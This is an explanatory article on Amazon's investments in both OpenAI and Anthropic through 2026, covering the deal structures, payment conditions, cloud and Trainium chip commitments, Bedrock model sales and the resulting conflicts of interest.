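# Amazon's Investments in Both OpenAI and Anthropic

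## Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic before February 2026

Amazon, the American retailer and cloud computing company, holds large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete to build the most capable general AI models. It invested about $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Investors and critics have since argued about why Amazon wanted stakes in both and what happens when a supplier owns part of its customers.

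Amazon's interest in AI runs mainly through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, which rents out computing power from data centres around the world. AWS is the largest cloud provider and has long earned much of Amazon's profit. Its main competitors are Microsoft, whose cloud is called Azure, and Google. The industry calls the three companies hyperscalers. OpenAI, led by chief executive Sam Altman, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees, including Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario runs the company, which makes a family of models called Claude and sells them mostly to businesses. Companies that train models at this level are called frontier labs.

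### Why labs and cloud companies need each other

To train a large language model, a lab processes vast amounts of text on specialised chips, with hundreds of thousands of them in the largest clusters. It needs more chips to answer users' requests, which is called inference. The cloud investor Charles Fitzgerald told Roytburg (2025), in *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game*, that "training clusters are the worst business" because they cost a great deal, are used heavily for a short time and lose their value when the chipmaker Nvidia releases something better. By October 2025 OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure, according to Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025). No frontier lab could pay for computing on that scale from its sales, so the labs turned to investors, some of the richest of which were the companies that sold them the computing.

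A cloud company has several reasons to invest in an AI lab. The most obvious is that a lab is an enormous customer. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Roytburg that investing in OpenAI would help Amazon keep its new data centres full.

A lab also supplies Amazon with models to resell. Amazon's Bedrock service lets businesses use AI models from Amazon and other companies in the same cloud where they already keep their data. Amazon has its own Nova models, but much of Bedrock's appeal is the choice it offers, and customers who cannot find a model they want there have a reason to move their work to Azure or Google.

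Amazon also designs a processor called Trainium for training and running AI models, and offers it as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's chips. Customers were sceptical of it for years. When a frontier lab trains its best models on Trainium, other customers can see that the chip is capable of the work, and the lab's engineers help fix its remaining problems.

### Amazon's $8 billion in Anthropic

In 2023 Amazon had a reputation as a laggard in AI. Fortune's *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in ChatGPT rival Anthropic* (2023) reported that it had neither a hit AI product nor a well-known lab as an exclusive partner, while Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and ran its software. Anthropic was available as a partner but already had ties to Google. Earlier that year, Google had paid $300 million for a reported 10% of the company and become its "preferred cloud provider", according to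 Meyer's *Amazon has good reason to become Anthropic's new AI BFF* (2023).

On September 25, 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. Anthropic named AWS its primary cloud provider, planned to run most of its work on AWS, and agreed to build future models on Amazon's chips. Amazon announced a second $4 billion investment on November 22, 2024, when Anthropic also made AWS its primary training partner.

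Amazon paid its investment in Anthropic in stages. The first payment was a note for $1.25 billion, according to CRN's *Amazon Completes $4B Investment In AI Startup Anthropic* (2024). Amazon had until the end of March 2024 to add the remaining $2.75 billion, and did so days before the deadline, according to *Amazon injects another $2.75 billion into startup founded by siblings* (Day and Metz, 2024). Amazon's annual report for 2025, filed with the US securities regulator, gives a total of $5.3 billion up to the end of 2024, which leaves about $1.3 billion for the last part of that year (Amazon, 2026).

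| When Amazon paid | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2023 | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| March 2024 | $2.75 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Later in 2024 | about $1.3 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.3 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion | $8.0 billion |

All of this took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares in the borrower. If the borrower's value rises before the loan converts, the shares the lender would receive become worth more than the loan, and the note gains value. Anthropic's notes convert into preferred stock, a class of shares with special rights, such as a claim to be repaid before ordinary shareholders if the company fails. Amazon's preferred stock has no voting rights.

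Some of the notes converted to preferred stock in the first quarter of 2025 and more in the third. At the end of that year, Amazon valued its preferred stock at $14.8 billion and its remaining notes at $45.8 billion, for a total of $60.6 billion. It had invested $8 billion. Of the $45.8 billion, $39.5 billion was gain that Amazon had not yet counted as profit. Under accounting rules, gains on the notes don't count toward reported profit until the notes convert, while changes in the value of the preferred stock count whenever a new funding round sets a new price. After Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion, Amazon booked a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion without selling anything. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, noted that AWS earned $11.4 billion in operating profit that quarter.

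Amazon's first agreement with Anthropic also covered how the companies would work together. Claude had been on Bedrock since April 2023, and the agreement secured future versions for AWS customers, with early access to some features, including fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own data. Amazon's own developers could also build with Claude. By the time of the second investment, tens of thousands of companies were using Claude through Bedrock.

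Anthropic helped develop Amazon's Trainium chips as well as using them. Anthropic said its engineers wrote low-level code that runs directly on Trainium, contributed to the software that Amazon ships with the chip, and worked with the designers at Annapurna Labs, the AWS unit that develops it. The largest product of this collaboration is Project Rainier, an $11 billion complex of data centres that Amazon opened in autumn 2025. By February 2026 it held more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which Anthropic was using to train Claude, and Amazon called it the largest AI computing cluster in operation. Amazon had by then taken delivery of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, so more than a third of them were in a cluster that served a single lab.

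Anthropic was the main proof that Trainium worked, but Sag suggested to Roytburg that the company had turned to Amazon's chips largely because it could not get enough of Nvidia's. Anthropic also had other backers. Google remained a shareholder and a cloud partner, and Anthropic had promised to use Google's chips as well. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Microsoft had committed $5 billion and Nvidia $10 billion to the company.

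### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

Amazon could not easily have struck the same bargain with OpenAI. According to Reuters, Microsoft had the exclusive right to build new computing infrastructure for OpenAI from 2019. On January 21, 2025, Microsoft gave up exclusivity on new capacity but kept a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any additional computing before going to anyone else (Microsoft, 2025). This opened the way for Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Amazon, however, could still supply new capacity only if Microsoft turned the business down.

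Two other restrictions hurt Amazon at least as much. OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, ran only on Azure, and OpenAI could not develop products jointly with third parties. GeekWire, which reviewed the filings on the 2026 deal, thought that this ban and the right of first refusal probably explain why Amazon and OpenAI had not reached a deal sooner. That inference fits what had made the Anthropic investment worthwhile to Amazon as a cloud company, namely computing contracts and models for Bedrock. The restrictions on OpenAI covered both of these, though not who could buy its shares.

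Microsoft gave up some of its rights over OpenAI on October 28, 2025, when a reorganisation turned OpenAI's business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published that day ended Microsoft's right of first refusal and let OpenAI develop some products with third parties. In exchange, OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also became free to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) alone or with partners other than OpenAI. AGI is loosely defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at most kinds of thinking.

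Microsoft kept the exclusive right to host OpenAI's API on Azure until AGI, along with any API products that OpenAI developed with other companies. OpenAI's other products could run on any cloud. Amazon could now compete freely to sell computing to OpenAI, and the two could build products together as long as these were not API products. Amazon still could not offer the models behind ChatGPT alongside Claude on Bedrock. The only OpenAI models there were open-weight ones, which anyone may download and run.

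### From a nondisclosure agreement to $50 billion

GeekWire found a reference in the filings to a mutual nondisclosure agreement between Amazon and OpenAI dated May 23, 2023, four months before Amazon first invested in Anthropic. Companies sign such agreements before sharing confidential information, so Amazon was probably exploring some kind of business with OpenAI before it settled on Anthropic. What they discussed and how far the talks went are not public.

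On November 3, 2025, six days after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended, OpenAI (2025) announced a contract to spend $38 billion on AWS computing over seven years. OpenAI would start using AWS immediately, and AWS aimed to have all of the capacity running before the end of 2026. The contract covered both training new models and running ChatGPT. The relationship was much more limited than Amazon's with Anthropic, because Amazon acquired no shares and OpenAI would use hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, with no announced role for Trainium.

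By December, Amazon was in talks to invest $10 billion or more in OpenAI at a valuation above $500 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Raise At Least $10 Billion From Amazon* (2025). OpenAI would also use Amazon's chips under the deal. The money would help OpenAI pay for the servers it had promised to rent, including those from AWS. By then, OpenAI relied on at least five cloud companies. Sag thought OpenAI's use of the chips mattered most to Amazon. "If OpenAI uses your hardware at any scale, that's a huge validation," he told Roytburg.

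On January 29, 2026, Bloomberg's *Amazon in Talks to Invest $50 Billion in OpenAI, Expand Ties* (2026) reported that Amazon might invest up to $50 billion, five times the figure from six weeks earlier and as much as half of a funding round of up to $100 billion. The Free Press Journal's *After 16,000 Layoffs, Amazon Looking To Invest $50 Billion In OpenAI* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the round could value OpenAI at up to $830 billion. Amazon had confirmed about 16,000 corporate job cuts only days before. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, was personally leading the negotiations with Altman.

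The talks had also widened beyond money and servers, as Amazon wanted OpenAI's models for its own products and employees. *Amazon Discusses Getting Special Access to OpenAI Tech* (Gardizy, Perloff and Efrati, 2026) reported on February 4 that OpenAI might have to assign its own researchers and engineers to build customised models for Amazon. One possible use was the voice assistant Alexa. Its AI-based successor, Alexa+, had only just become available to everyone in the United States, nearly a year after its launch (Fortune, 2026). Jassy later said that Amazon had already counted on the OpenAI partnership when it announced plans for $200 billion of capital spending in 2026. If so, Amazon considered a deal likely by early February.

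At the end of the month, it was still unclear how much of the $50 billion was guaranteed. On February 25, two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) cited a report from The Information that Amazon would pay $15 billion upfront and the other $35 billion only if OpenAI went public or reached an AGI milestone. SoftBank and Nvidia were each planning to invest $30 billion alongside Amazon.

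## What Amazon paid, promised and received in each deal

On February 27, 2026, Amazon agreed to buy $15 billion of OpenAI's shares at the end of March and committed to buying another $35 billion later. The same day, OpenAI agreed to spend $100 billion more on AWS, and the companies signed a collaboration agreement on products they would build and sell together. Amazon filed a partly redacted copy of the letter that governs the $35 billion purchase with the US securities regulator. Amazon did not publish the cloud contract or the collaboration agreement, so outsiders know about those mainly from the companies' announcements.

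Amazon supplied almost half of OpenAI's $110 billion funding round, and SoftBank and Nvidia put up $30 billion each. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, or $840 billion including it. Microsoft had not joined at that point, but GeekWire noted a CNBC report that it still had the option.

Under Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the published letter, the company would first buy 21,812,252 shares of a new class, Series C preferred stock, and later another 50,895,254 for $34,999,999,447.98. Both purchases work out at about $687.69 a share. The letter also mentions Series C-NV shares, where "NV" probably stands for non-voting. Amazon did not buy that class, so its OpenAI shares may carry votes, unlike its Anthropic shares. The formal buyer was a Nevada subsidiary, whose payments Amazon guaranteed unconditionally.

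### When Amazon had to pay the other $35 billion

OpenAI (2026) announced that the $35 billion would follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met." The contract, however, required Amazon to pay only if one of two events happened by December 31, 2028. If neither did, the commitment would lapse. Amazon could also choose to pay early.

Amazon only had to email OpenAI a notice to pay early. It could buy some or all of the remaining shares, as often as it liked, and each sale would close on the sixth business day after the notice. OpenAI could usually delay a sale by up to 20 more business days, but only for regulatory reasons.

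One of the two events that could force Amazon to pay was a milestone, which the letter calls the "Mandatory Funding Event". After reaching it, OpenAI had two business days to tell Amazon, which then had five business days to buy everything that was left. The definition of the milestone is blacked out. Amazon's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that accompanied the letter, refers only to OpenAI "meeting specified milestones", in the plural.

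The other event was a public offering or direct listing of OpenAI's shares in the United States. Companies usually file a draft prospectus confidentially with the regulator first and publish it later. OpenAI had to notify Amazon after the confidential filing and at least six weeks before it expected to list. Amazon then had to buy all the remaining shares four weeks after the notice or five business days after the public filing, whichever came later. The money would normally reach OpenAI before its shares began trading. If a condition delayed the payment until after the listing, Amazon would receive publicly traded common stock instead of preferred stock.

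Amazon would pay the February price of $687.69 a share whether it chose to buy or was required to. The letter also extended the usual protections against dilution to shares that Amazon had not yet bought. If OpenAI's value rose, Amazon could still buy at the February price. If OpenAI's value fell, Amazon could wait, but a listing or the milestone would require it to buy the shares for more than they were worth.

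Amazon could refuse to pay if OpenAI was insolvent or had agreed to sell itself, or if regulators had not given the necessary approvals. It could also refuse because of certain "Specified Events", which the published letter doesn't define, or if OpenAI failed to meet two conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements". The text of those conditions is entirely blacked out, but the heading suggests that Amazon's duty to invest depended partly on how the cloud contract or the collaboration was going. The definition of a "Material Breach" is also missing.

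The letter does explicitly link the investment to the business partnership in one way. If either company validly ended the collaboration agreement before Amazon had paid in full, Amazon would no longer have to buy the remaining shares, and OpenAI would no longer have to sell them. OpenAI could then lose up to $35 billion of funding, and Amazon could lose its right to buy at the old price. The collaboration agreement is not public, so outsiders don't know what would have allowed either company to end it.

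If one company broke its promise, the other could ask a Delaware court to order it to go through with the sale. Except in cases of fraud or wilful misconduct, the letter limited the money either could recover to the part of the $35 billion Amazon had not yet paid.

### Was artificial general intelligence a trigger?

Two days before the signing, while the companies were still negotiating, The Information reported that the alternative to a public offering was an AGI milestone, according to Reuters. Much of the report proved accurate, since the published letter has the same split between $15 billion and $35 billion and also lists a public offering as a trigger. That makes the AGI part more believable, but it remains unconfirmed because the definition is blacked out.

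In a joint interview with Jassy on the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause, but the remark is compatible with a clause that made Amazon pay when OpenAI reached AGI. Altman was talking about deals that end at AGI. OpenAI already had an agreement of that kind with Microsoft, whose exclusive right to host OpenAI's API lasted only until then. Under a clause that made Amazon pay at AGI, the partnership would continue and Amazon would own more of the company.

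A later article by 张 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, summarised a Financial Times report of August 1 and described the two conditions as a public listing and a major breakthrough in AI technology. That is close to The Information's account, although "breakthrough" could also mean something well short of AGI.

### What OpenAI agreed to buy

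The new cloud contract added $100 billion over eight years, an average of $12.5 billion a year, to the $38 billion that OpenAI had promised AWS in November 2025. The total is now $138 billion. The spending may not follow that timetable. Amazon said in its first-quarter *Form 10-Q* (2026) that revenue from long cloud contracts depends on how much customers use and how well Amazon meets its obligations, and that it can arrive after a contract's original end date.

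The November contract was for Nvidia chips. Under the new one, OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. The industry measures large-scale computing capacity by the electricity it draws, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear power plant. The capacity will come from Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips. Trainium3 went on sale in December 2025 with four times the performance of its predecessor and 40% better energy efficiency, according to Tom's Hardware. Amazon expected to begin delivering Trainium4 in 2027, with more memory and much faster calculations on four-bit numbers, which are less precise but quicker to process.

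OpenAI was therefore committing partly to a chip that did not yet exist as a product. Amazon took on some of that risk, since the contract includes obligations on the performance of AWS chips, according to Amazon's quarterly report. Neither company has published what the chips must achieve or what happens if they fall short. Amazon said in its first-quarter results that OpenAI's two gigawatts of Trainium capacity would begin "ramping in 2027", so OpenAI's endorsement of Trainium in February 2026 was a promise of future use.

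The February announcement was also vague about what OpenAI would do with the chips. It listed "other advanced workloads" and the products that OpenAI and Amazon would sell through AWS, but did not mention training OpenAI's main models. Amazon's first-quarter results described the capacity as powering OpenAI's "frontier models and advanced workloads", which could include training.

### What the companies agreed to build and sell

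The main joint product was to be the Stateful Runtime Environment, which would run OpenAI's models inside Bedrock. An ordinary API is stateless, so each request has to include everything the model needs from earlier ones. A stateful environment keeps the context and the record of earlier work between requests, and gives the model access to computing power, software tools and an identity with permissions. This is useful for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. For example, an agent that reconciles a company's accounts over several days could resume each morning where it had stopped.

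The distinction between stateful and stateless services also mattered contractually. In a joint statement on the day of the Amazon deal, Microsoft and OpenAI said that Azure's exclusive right to OpenAI's API still covered stateless connections. Amazon and OpenAI could present a stateful service as a different kind of product, and they expected to launch one within a few months.

AWS also became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses to build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI could still sell Frontier itself. According to GeekWire, Frontier would continue to run on Microsoft's Azure, so Amazon would sell a product hosted by its main competitor. Microsoft would also earn money from Amazon's sales, because it receives a share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue through other cloud companies.

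Finally, OpenAI and Amazon agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. Amazon's teams could adapt these models further, and they would supplement Amazon's own Nova models. The announcement did not mention Alexa or specify whether OpenAI would assign its own researchers to the work, as The Information had reported during the talks.

By October, Amazon was selling more of OpenAI's technology than the February agreement had provided for. Amazon (2026) reported in its third-quarter results that it had added several of OpenAI's newest models to Bedrock, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, along with two built for cybersecurity. It had also opened a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, a service "powered by OpenAI" that helps companies build and run agents. This service is the closest match in the results to the Stateful Runtime Environment, which the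 highlights do not mention by name. Amazon also listed OpenAI among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since its previous results, but gave no amounts, so OpenAI's total commitment may now exceed $138 billion.

### How Amazon paid OpenAI

Amazon bought the first $15 billion of shares in the first quarter, as agreed. It then paid the rest much faster than the contract required, investing $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the remaining $21.3 billion after the quarter ended on June 30. The last two figures come from the quarterly report Amazon filed on July 31, as summarised in *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a news item from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体).

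| When Amazon paid OpenAI | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2026 | $15.0 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $13.7 billion | $28.7 billion |
| July 2026 | $21.3 billion | $50.0 billion |

OpenAI received the last of the money in the final week of July, according to the Financial Times report that 张 summarised, and neither of the two triggers had been met. OpenAI had not gone public, and outsiders cannot check whether it had reached the milestone because they don't know what the milestone was.

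The Information reported that Amazon did not explain why it had paid, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. The Financial Times's sources said Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April.

Amazon had little reason, on price alone, to buy the shares early. It had the right to buy at $687.69 a share until the end of 2028, and waiting would have let it keep its cash and perhaps never have to pay. But it would lose that right if the collaboration agreement ended. If Amazon expected OpenAI to list its shares soon, it gave up very little by paying a few months early. Otherwise, the early payment looks more like support for a business partner than an attempt to get the best terms.

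Amazon could afford its investments in OpenAI and Anthropic. At the end of March, it held $143 billion in cash and easily sold securities, after borrowing $53 billion in long-term debt during the quarter. But the investments came on top of record spending on data centres and equipment. In the year to September, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, excluding its investments in the two labs.

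If OpenAI lists its shares, Amazon's preferred stock will convert into common stock. Amazon told investors it expected to be subject to a customary lock-up, a period after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell.

### How much of OpenAI Amazon owns

The terms of the February round imply a 5.95% stake for Amazon's $50 billion, based on OpenAI's value of $840 billion after the investment. By August, the reported valuation had risen to about $852 billion, which would be consistent with more investors adding $12 billion to the round. At that valuation, Amazon's stake would be about 5.9%.

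The Financial Times and Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, put the stake lower, at about 5%. At a valuation of $852 billion, 5% of OpenAI would be worth less than $43 billion, about $7 billion less than Amazon had just paid for its stake. Amazon declined to comment on the stake's size, and 张's summary does not explain the difference. The 5% figure may be loosely rounded or based on a different count of OpenAI's shares.

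### The new deal with Anthropic in April 2026

In April, less than two months after the OpenAI announcement, Amazon expanded its deal with Anthropic. It said it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more later, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested, for a possible total of $33 billion.

Amazon's first-quarter report describes the $20 billion as a financing facility, a standing arrangement under which Anthropic can draw money from Amazon if and when it chooses. None of the money was available when the companies signed, and more becomes available as Amazon delivers agreed amounts of computing capacity. Amazon's announcement described the $20 billion as "tied to certain commercial milestones", which could be mistaken for sales targets for Anthropic.

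Anthropic can draw on its facility whenever it needs cash, provided Amazon has delivered enough computing. If Amazon builds its data centres late, Anthropic gets access to the money late, although it would presumably have less computing to pay for. OpenAI, by contrast, could not demand the rest of Amazon's money unless it reached the milestone or prepared to go public, though Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted.

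Each time Anthropic draws money, it gives Amazon new convertible notes, or common stock if Anthropic has already gone public. The facility expires 30 months after a public offering or a similar event. Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, so the money could remain available into 2029.

Amazon also received an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds, and any amount it invested would reduce the facility equally. It appears to have used the full option within weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reported, from Amazon's second-quarter filing, that the company bought $5 billion each of Series G and Series H preferred stock between April and June. The Series H purchase reduced the facility to $15 billion. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) gave the same total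 for the quarter. By the end of June, Amazon had therefore invested $18 billion in Anthropic, which could obtain up to $15 billion more.

Amazon put $60 billion into OpenAI and Anthropic in the first seven months of 2026. It had taken more than two years to invest its first $8 billion in Anthropic.

### What Anthropic agreed to buy

In April, Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Its October prospectus put the commitment at no less than $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, according to EconoTimes. That is an average of at least $11 billion a year, slightly less than the average under OpenAI's new contract.

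Anthropic secured up to five gigawatts of capacity for training its models and running them for customers. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with the right to buy later generations as they become available. It also covers tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose chip. Amazon expected to bring a significant amount of the Trainium3 capacity online during 2026. Like the OpenAI contract, this one includes obligations on how AWS's chips perform.

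Anthropic's commitment works out at $22 billion per gigawatt and OpenAI's at $50 billion, but the comparison is unreliable. Anthropic will spend at least $110 billion for up to five gigawatts, so its cost per gigawatt could be higher. OpenAI's $100 billion includes two gigawatts of Trainium but may also pay for other services, so its cost per gigawatt could be lower.

Anthropic was already training Claude on Trainium chips, while OpenAI would not use many of them before 2027. AWS remained Anthropic's primary provider for training and cloud services, a status OpenAI did not give it.

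The April agreement also gave Amazon more to sell. Over 100,000 customers were already using Claude on AWS, mostly through Bedrock. They could now also use Anthropic's own developer platform through their AWS accounts, with the same bill and access controls. Anthropic also planned to run more of its models in Amazon's data centres in Asia and Europe.

The table compares Amazon's deals with the two companies. The amounts paid are as of the end of July 2026 for OpenAI and the end of June for Anthropic.

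| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First investment | March 2026 | Third quarter of 2023 |
| Most that Amazon agreed to invest | $50 billion | $33 billion |
| Amount paid | $50 billion | $18 billion |
| Amount still available | None | Up to $15 billion |
| What controlled the later payments | Amazon could pay at any time; a secret milestone or a public listing could force it to | Anthropic can draw money as Amazon delivers computing capacity |
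| What Amazon receives | Series C preferred stock | Convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock; common stock for draws after a listing |
| Lab's commitment to AWS | $138 billion: $38 billion over seven years from November 2025, and $100 billion over eight years | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Trainium capacity | About 2 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Up to 5 gigawatts, with some chips already in use |
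| Chip generations | Trainium3 and Trainium4 | Trainium2 to Trainium4, with the right to buy later ones |
| What AWS can sell | OpenAI models and agent services on Bedrock; the Frontier platform | Claude on Bedrock; Anthropic's developer platform |
| For Amazon's own products | Customised OpenAI models | Access to Claude for Amazon's developers |
| Main terms not public | The funding milestone, several conditions for payment, the cloud contract and the collaboration agreement | The delivery milestones and the chip-performance terms |

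## Amazon's case: customers want every leading model

On February 27, 2026, the day Amazon announced the OpenAI investment, the television host Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Andy Jassy how it would change Amazon's relationship with Anthropic. Jassy replied that the relationship was still very strong, that many AWS customers used Claude through Bedrock, and that Anthropic was training the next version of Claude on Trainium. "They've always had multiple partners, and we do too," he said (CNBC, *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Speak*, 2026).

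The answer is accurate but incomplete. Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did, and Microsoft and Nvidia invested later. But Amazon would now own part of two companies that compete for the same customers, while a lab that uses several suppliers doesn't own them. Jassy defended doing business with both labs but said little about owning shares in both.

He justified the OpenAI stake on its own merits. He expected OpenAI to be "one of the very big winners" in AI, thought Amazon could help it, and predicted a good long-term return. He did not call the stake a hedge (a holding that gains when another loses), which would have implied some doubt about Anthropic.

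### A choice of models in one place

Amazon's main argument is about what AWS customers want. In Amazon's annual shareholder letter in April, Jassy wrote that customers want AI models to run near their other applications because this reduces delays and lets them keep the security controls they already use.

The best model for a customer depends on the task, and the labs regularly overtake each other. Ruba Borno, who manages AWS's relationships with resellers and consultants, said in October that some customers care most about speed and others about cost, and that the best model for writing code may not be the best for analysing a business. *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Bedrock offered more than a hundred models by then. Justin Copie, whose company Innovative Solutions moves customers' AI work to AWS, told Haranas that most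 models were now smart enough that choosing between them was a business decision. Copie earns money from those moves, which gives him a reason to make this argument, but he also hears directly what customers ask for.

A large selection of models is more useful with a router, which is software that sends each request to the most suitable model. An insurance company, for example, might use a small model to sort incoming claims and a more powerful one to assess the disputed ones. If the small model cost a tenth as much per request and could handle nine requests in ten, the company's bill would be 81% lower than if it used the powerful model for everything.

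A router can choose only from the models it has access to, so a cloud with both labs' models can make better matches than a cloud with one. AWS chief Matt Garman predicted in April that customers would increasingly combine models that specialise in planning, reasoning and writing code. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, pointed out that this would also give cloud companies more influence. If AWS's software chooses the model, the customer has less reason to care which lab made it.

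Customer demand alone doesn't explain why Amazon needed to buy shares. Amazon sells Meta's Llama models on Bedrock without being a major shareholder in Meta, and a similar sales agreement might have been enough for OpenAI's models. The best reply is that OpenAI could not sign one because Microsoft still had exclusive rights to its API. Amazon's money gave OpenAI a reason to renegotiate those rights. The Financial Times's sources said Amazon agreed to pay the full $50 billion only after OpenAI had renegotiated them, which suggests that the investment helped Amazon get the models.

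### The cost of not having OpenAI's models

At an event in San Francisco on April 28, Garman admitted that the gap in Bedrock's selection had been a problem. He said that for the last couple of years AWS had "forced" customers to go elsewhere for OpenAI's models, according to GeekWire. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reported that customers who wanted OpenAI's latest technology went to Microsoft for the first three years of the AI boom. Microsoft's cloud also offered Claude, so customers could get both labs' models there but not from AWS.

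OpenAI was losing sales too. Its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, wrote in an internal memo that the Microsoft partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are." GeekWire reported that she called demand for the AWS offering "frankly staggering", although the quoted passages contain no figures.

It's harder to tell how much business AWS lost. Its revenue grew 36.7% in the second quarter of 2026, the fifth straight quarter of accelerating growth, according to a transcript of Amazon's July earnings call published by VectorShift. The acceleration therefore began about a year before OpenAI's main models reached Bedrock. AWS was also short of computing capacity. Jassy said it wouldn't be able to meet all the demand in 2026, even after Amazon added $20 billion to its spending plans for the year, and he expected the same in 2027, according to CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings*.

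AWS could sell all the capacity it built, so losing some customers would not have reduced its immediate revenue much. The larger risk was losing more of their business later. Jassy argued in July that companies using AI also buy more ordinary computing and storage, often from the same cloud. A customer who went to Microsoft for the models behind ChatGPT might eventually have moved the rest of its work there.

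### OpenAI's models reach Bedrock

On April 27, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. AWS launched OpenAI's models on Bedrock less than 24 hours later. GPT-5.4 was available in preview and GPT-5.5 was due soon, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Bedrock Managed Agents also launched in limited preview. GeekWire reported that the companies had called the agents service the Stateful Runtime Environment in February. The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring* noted that the new terms removed legal concerns the February agreement had raised at Microsoft.

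Garman said the partnership had been in motion for "the last six to nine months" (Heath, 2026, *How Amazon got OpenAI back*). That puts its start between late July and late October 2025, when Microsoft still had its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing. Garman also predicted that AWS would be a better partner to OpenAI than Microsoft had been. He said AWS and OpenAI share revenue under the new arrangement, but he would not give the terms (Oreskovic, 2026, *AWS CEO Matt Garman sees huge business opportunity for Amazon*).

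Bedrock was already growing very quickly before OpenAI's models arrived. In his April letter, Jassy wrote that Bedrock had processed more tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) in the first quarter of 2026 than in all previous years combined. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), he said in October that token volume had risen nearly 17-fold in a year and that spending by Fortune 500 companies had risen nearly sevenfold. He thought Bedrock could become as large as EC2, AWS's service for renting out basic computing power.

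Those figures cover all of Bedrock and don't separate OpenAI's models from Anthropic's, so they show that customers want to use AI models through AWS, but not how much adding OpenAI contributed. Amazon did keep its promise to offer both labs' models. By October, Bedrock customers could choose between recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and AWS's sales teams were working with both labs to sell them.

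### Has AWS done this before?

At HumanX, an AI conference in San Francisco, Garman answered questions in early April about conflicts of interest. He said AWS had long worked with its competitors, according to Digital Today's summary of an April 8 TechCrunch report. AWS could not develop every cloud service itself, he said, so it relied on outside companies and inevitably competed with some of them. Garman said AWS's principle was not to give its own products an unfair advantage.

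AWS's history partly supports him. Netflix, which competes with Amazon's video service, decided in 2008 to move its applications to AWS. Amazon also promotes its Trainium chips as an alternative to Nvidia's while remaining a large Nvidia customer. It announced this spring that it would install more than a million Nvidia processors, starting in 2026. In a May interview with CNBC (2026), Jassy said he expected the partnership with Nvidia to last as long as he could foresee, because some customers would always want Nvidia's chips.

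But Amazon does not own a large part of Netflix or Nvidia. Garman's principle is also about AWS favouring its own products over a partner's, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete mainly with each other. When chips are scarce, AWS has to decide which lab gets them first, and its sales teams may have to recommend one lab's model over the other's. AWS could favour either lab without breaking a promise not to favour itself.

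Owning shares in both labs could make Amazon more even-handed, because it would lose money if either did badly. It could also tempt Amazon to favour the lab it could gain more from. Garman's reported answer doesn't address either possibility.

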